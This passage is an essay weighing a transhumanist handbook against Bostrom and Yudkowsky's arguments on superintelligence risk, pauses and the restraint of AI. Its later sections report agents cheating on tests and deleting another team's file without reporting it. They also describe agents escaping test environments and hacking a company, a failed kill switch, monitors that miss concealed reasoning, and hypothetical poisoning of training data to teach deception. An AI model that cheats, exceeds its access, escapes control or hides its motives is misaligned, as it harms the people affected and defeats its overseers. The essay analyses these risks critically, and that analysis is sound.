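Ted Peters, a theologian in Berkeley who wrote chapter 62, calls himself a sympathiser with "a critical eye" in *Ted Peters*, a statement on the IAmTranshuman website (Peters, 2020). He applauds transhumanists for working towards a better future but warns that human sin may turn technology to destruction long before they reach it. Speth made a similar diagnosis without the theology. Peters adds that better tools give the same vices more power, which is a good reason to doubt that technology can make up for bad behaviour.

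In *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian*, Peters (2019) asks whether it would be moral to sacrifice *Homo sapiens* so that a superintelligent species could survive. In Patheos' *H+ 2* (2022), he pictures the public theologian boarding the transhumanist train with one foot still on the platform, unsure whether to speed it up or slam on the brakes.

### Doubts about the forecasts

Mariana Todorova examines the people who make and believe predictions about AI. In the abstract of chapter 13, Todorova calls the forecast that humanity is about to create artificial intelligence a powerful "megatrend". Todorova argues that such trends promote attractive ideas as a "mass culture" of science and often take authority away from science itself. According to Todorova, the United Nations, the World Economic Forum and most prestigious universities already base policies on the forecast. Since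 nobody can know the future, Todorova asks whether people are biased towards optimism or pessimism about it.

Either bias is possible. People who want AI to cure ageing have a motive to believe in it, and frightening predictions attract attention. But explaining why a belief is popular does not show whether it is true. An institution can also prepare for AGI without being sure that it is coming, just as a city can build flood defences without knowing when the next flood will be.

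David Wood argues for preparing early. His chapter, "Towards Sustainable Superabundance", is in the handbook's part on society and ethics, but he wrote most fully about the singularity later, in *The Singularity Principles*. In one part of that work, Transpolitica's *The question of urgency*, Wood writes that AGI as early as 2030 "cannot easily be ruled out", although he finds it more credible that it will arrive some time before 2050.

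Wood's reason is that nobody knows how closely AI's missing abilities are connected. If there were seven, for example, and researchers had a promising idea about one, they might find it harder than expected, solve it and have six left, or find that the solution also supplies several of the others. Wood therefore thinks it is a mistake to insist that AGI cannot come before a certain date.

Wood compares AI researchers to Columbus, who thought that Japan was about 3,700 kilometres west of the Canary Islands. Columbus's critics correctly put the distance at nearly 20,000, but neither side expected a continent on the way. Researchers who fall short of AGI might likewise discover some other form of intelligence that helps them to get there. Wood also counts 16 approaches to improving AI, which can form 120 pairs, and says that adding a third approach takes the number of combinations above five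 thousand. There are only 560 ways to choose three approaches from 16, but the error matters little because the number of combinations doesn't show how many of them work.

Many unlikely disasters can't be ruled out, so that alone is a weak reason for urgency. Wood argues more convincingly that preparation takes time. Powerful interests will resist new rules, and governments took decades to act on climate change, so people may need to start now even if AGI is twenty or thirty years away. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* Wood adds that once superintelligent AI has emerged it will probably be too late, because matters will be "out of human hands". He fears that people could lose control without choosing to, whereas Hawley considers only whether they could give up their decisions.

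The two writers agree that it is hard to say what a good machine should do. Wood would like to build kindness to humans deep into an AGI, but he expects philosophers, theologians, politicians and engineers to define kindness differently.

### The technical doubts in December 2026

In his chapter, finished in October 2018, Hawley wrote that machine-learning systems could learn only specific tasks and that the world was "a long way away" from anything like the Computer Council. He also repeated the computer scientist Judea Pearl's complaint that the field had settled for "curve fitting", or finding patterns in data, instead of working towards AGI.

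AI has since moved far beyond that description. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, so this was joint work, but few people in 2018 would have expected a curve-fitting program to contribute to such a proof.

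The Remote Labor Index is a better test of breadth. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A system that still fails on most of the projects can't do the full range of human intellectual work, but it is no longer confined to specific tasks, and Hawley's "long way" now seems to greatly overstate the remaining distance.

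Hawley warned that when someone says "an AI could never do X", someone else tends to build an AI that does it, so he called the hope of a technical solution only "probably" wrong. Wood gives a later example, the investor Kai-Fu Lee's 2021 prediction that AI would probably still struggle with creative thinking in 2041. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came fifteen years before that date.

The proof is also relevant to Hawley's worry about machines that nobody can understand. Its first version was 17 million lines long and would take more than six months to read at one line a second without sleep. Mathematicians could still rely on it because they had an exact statement to prove and an independent program to check each step. For freelance work, the client's instructions and the professional's finished job provide a looser standard.

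A tax law has no comparable standard, because citizens want different things from it. Hawley's claim that politics is not a well-defined task therefore still holds, and a more capable AI would face the same disagreement. His claim that people cannot abdicate has become harder to believe. A government that kept finding an AI's advice better than its ministers' might gradually stop checking it, and Hawley's argument doesn't rule that out.

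## How the handbook compares with Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made the best-known case that superintelligence could destroy humanity, come from the same movement as most of the handbook's contributors. Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher David Pearce in early 1998. Bostrom (2005) writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that they wanted a more academically respectable movement, free of the "cultishness" that some critics saw in its earlier gatherings. Yudkowsky first wrote as an advocate of the singularity.

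Transhumanists have never agreed about the singularity. In 2005 Bostrom reported that some thought it likely, while others expected no sudden or dramatic change from AI. He added that transhumanism doesn't depend on superintelligence, since better drugs, prosthetics and computer interfaces could also transform human life. Contributors who write about longevity or art therefore don't need to address the question, but those who promise that superintelligence will rescue humanity need to answer people who expect the opposite.

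### The argument for danger

The argument starts with the intelligence explosion. In 1965 I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that it would be the last invention people would ever need to make. He added a condition, which Bostrom's history leaves out, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

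Good's reasoning explains how the process could begin, but not how fast it would run. Suppose AI made 80 days of a 100-day research project go five times faster, but the other 20 days, spent on things like waiting for experiments to finish on scarce chips, stayed the same. The project would take 36 days, and even an infinitely fast AI could not get it below 20. A true explosion would require machines to speed up almost every step, or to find methods that avoid the slow ones.

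Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, knowledge of chemistry is equally useful to a pharmacist and a poisoner. The thesis is easiest to accept if intelligence means skill at reaching goals, which is roughly how Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes intelligent behaviour. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also includes general wisdom, and some people would say that a wise mind must care about others. But a machine that surpassed people only at science, planning and persuasion could be dangerous without being wise. The thesis implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, not that bad goals are likely. The argument for danger also depends on the claim that engineers don't yet know how to give a machine the goals they intend.

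Instrumental convergence explains why a machine with the wrong goals might harm people without being hostile to them. A machine built to cure cancer and one built to calculate the digits of pi could both benefit from more computers, and both would fail if somebody switched them off. The incentive to gain resources and avoid shutdown is weaker for small tasks. For example, an assistant that has to book one train ticket by noon gains very little by seizing a data centre.

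The last step is that people might get no second attempt if they build a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Engineers usually learn from failures, and after a bridge falls they build the next one better. But a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have a reason to stop people changing them, and to behave well while people could still switch it off.

People who accept the form of this argument can still reach very different conclusions. Someone who thinks each of the four steps is 90% likely, given the ones before it, puts the chance of disaster at 66%. At 50% for each step, the chance is 6%, which is still alarming when everyone's life is at stake. The true risk could be higher than either figure, because people might lose control slowly, without an intelligence explosion.

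### A ban or a short pause

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that their proposed treaty would have no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help the world through the transition. This remedy is transhumanist, because it relies on enhancing people before building superintelligence.

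Bostrom replies that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette.

His simplest calculation assumes the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. If medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching at once would then lengthen the average life as long as the risk of annihilation was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This limit depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

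The 97% applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then asks how long to wait while researchers reduce the risk. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can test the real system, and to slow after a year or so. Many of his scenarios therefore favour rapid development followed by a pause of months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

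Bostrom's timing model probably makes waiting look worse than it is. To keep the mathematics simple, it assumes that people die at a constant rate of 1 in 40 a year before AGI. But 170,000 deaths a day add up to 62 million a year, or about 1 in 130 of the people now alive. Suppose that ten years of safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%. At Bostrom's rate, 74% of people alive today would live to see a successful launch after the delay, compared with 80% if the launch came at once. At the actual rate, about 88% would live to see it after the delay, so waiting would be better.

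Another objection is that Bostrom counts only people who already exist. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* ended by calling the reduction of existential risk our principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal point of view, which includes future generations. In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse the timing from that point of view too, and that other factors affect what is best overall. If the loss from extinction includes everyone who might have been born later, a much longer wait becomes reasonable. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

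The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. Unlike a patient choosing surgery, whoever launches a superintelligence chooses for everybody. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. These differing interests make it harder to defend letting a company choose the date.

### How far the handbook engages with the argument

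Lee's chapter cites Bostrom's 1998 essay on timing but nothing else by Bostrom and nothing by Yudkowsky. Todorova's chapter 13 is about predictions of AI, but its reference list includes nothing by either writer. Lee's list does include a 2017 news story about a Google AI that built another AI, which is close to Good's idea. Authors can know an argument without citing it, but readers who follow these references will not find the full argument for danger.

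Hawley comes closer to Bostrom and Yudkowsky when he grants that transformative AI could threaten humanity's existence. In his later work, Wood accepts something like the final step of their argument, because he fears that people will be unable to intervene once superintelligence exists.

Bostrom's 2026 paper would have suited Lee's argument better than the 1998 essay. Lee and Bostrom both want superintelligence for the good it could do. But Lee calls the fears about it greatly exaggerated, whereas Bostrom argues that launching it early can be worthwhile even if the danger is large. Bostrom's argument is sounder because it doesn't assume that the machine will be kind.

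### Does greater intelligence bring better values?

Atreides promises that a mASI would make society more ethical, and Lee compares an intelligent machine to a good doctor. Either can be right only if good values come with intelligence or somebody supplies them. If a mASI's human members supply the values, as Atreides could say, the collective might be no more ethical than its members, which is much less than he promises.

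Tests of today's AI agents give some evidence about whether ability and good conduct go together. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The rates varied enormously:

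| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is the most honest model in this test and one of the most capable public models, which might encourage Lee. But the seven best results all came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the ranking may reflect how those companies train their models. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute support this explanation. CyberScoop reports that the institute found no link between a model's ability and its tendency to cheat, and that researchers attributed the cheating to training methods. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% for three OpenAI models over 475 runs each,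 and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

Training could also go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose a company screened its training data for harmful material, but an attacker wrote stories that passed the screen and still taught the model to deceive people. A clean result from the screen is therefore good evidence that the model has good values only if the screen catches nearly everything that could teach it bad ones.

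The cheating tests have limits too. An agent may tamper with a score without having any lasting goal of its own, or behave perfectly because it has learned what testers look for. A more informative experiment would be to train a series of increasingly capable models by the same method and watch them in situations they could not recognise as tests. If misconduct fell as ability rose under several training methods, the results would support Lee and Atreides. If misconduct depended mainly on the training method, makers would have to supply good values themselves, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky believe.

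### May people restrain a superior mind?

Kelley forbids limits on a mind's enhancement but allows exceptions to save lives. Those exceptions could easily justify almost any restraint, because one chance in a thousand of killing 8 billion people amounts, on average, to 8 million deaths. Kelley could avoid this by requiring evidence that a particular machine is dangerous, much as the law generally requires evidence to confine a person. But a superintelligence that hid its goals would provide no such evidence until it was too late. The disagreement is therefore partly about who has the burden of proof.

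*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to deceive someone or avoid detection. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Passing a test is a harmless goal, but the agents pursued it by seeking access they were not supposed to have, as one would expect from instrumental convergence.

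These incidents justify restraining the agents involved, but they don't show that any of them would reach Kelley's threshold, or that confinement would harm them. A prisoner loses years of a short life, but a program that engineers pause and later restart may lose nothing. Even under SSIVA, then, a delay could wrong a machine only slightly. Bostrom's strongest argument against delay is about human patients who will die before it ends, so it doesn't apply to a machine that can be restarted later.

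Yudkowsky and Soares would ban research on better AI but welcome engineered human geniuses. Treating people and machines differently in this way conflicts with SSIVA, but they could reply that machines are riskier, because a human genius shares our basic emotions and can't make a million copies of itself overnight.

If people could reliably tell what a machine's goals were, they could restrain only the machines that threatened them, which would settle much of this dispute. Knowing whether confinement frustrates anything the machine cares about would settle more of it. But no finding can determine how much danger people must accept so that another mind can be free.

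### Will there be time to correct mistakes?

If Atreides's "upward spiral" of benefits began, mistakes could also spread through it, and people would have to notice and stop them. Whether people could do this depends partly on how fast AI begins to improve itself.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents did 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). On the same day, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for the industry to slow down. According to *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he thinks that AI will start improving itself within a few years and that nobody is ready for the consequences. His warning carries weight because he sees unreleased systems and has a commercial reason to play down the danger. The 3.1 figure is weaker evidence because it measures the quantity of work,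 and an agent might spend three days on a problem that a good researcher would solve in an hour. It also doesn't show whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner, which an intelligence explosion requires.

OpenAI has already had to correct mistakes. It paused some training for two weeks in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Under the new rules described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors would raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff would then have another 30 minutes to show it was a false alarm before they had to pause the run. On 20 September a research model nevertheless escaped a restricted training environment, and a kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its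 most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI set out its revised safeguards in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) explains that training now runs without an internet connection, a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order. That is a great improvement, but the 35 seconds begin only when somebody or something gives the order, and it is harder to notice that an order is needed. Some monitors read a model's written reasoning, which Fortune points out doesn't always reveal the model's real motives. Pachocki said that OpenAI designed its training to make this kind of concealment less likely.

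The episode partly supports both sides. People noticed the escape, stopped the training and strengthened the controls, which is how engineers normally learn. But the September escape came only weeks after the August measures, and the model was not a superintelligence trying to stay hidden. The recovery is therefore weak evidence that people could recover from the failure Yudkowsky fears.

Better tests might give earlier warning, but in Bostrom's own model, passing one test is only weak evidence of safety. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes a safety test 80% of the time, and a system with a 10% chance passes 90% of the time. If both levels of risk seemed equally likely beforehand, a pass would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 47%. Repeated tests would help more, as long as their results were independent and companies acted on them. OpenAI's *Towards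 safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results. But it calls full safety cases, the detailed arguments that industries such as aviation require, an "aspirational north star".

Competition may use up whatever time there is. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some releases, but neither is stopping. Bostrom's plan needs a company or government that will hold back a finished AGI just when it is most valuable.

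Researchers could test part of that plan now by hiding a harmful goal in each new generation of models and measuring how long an independent team takes to find and remove it. A short pause would look more promising if the team kept pace as the models grew more capable, while the case for Yudkowsky and Soares's ban would be stronger if the team fell further behind each time. The test could not show how a superintelligence would respond to the same treatment, because researchers would have to build one to find out.
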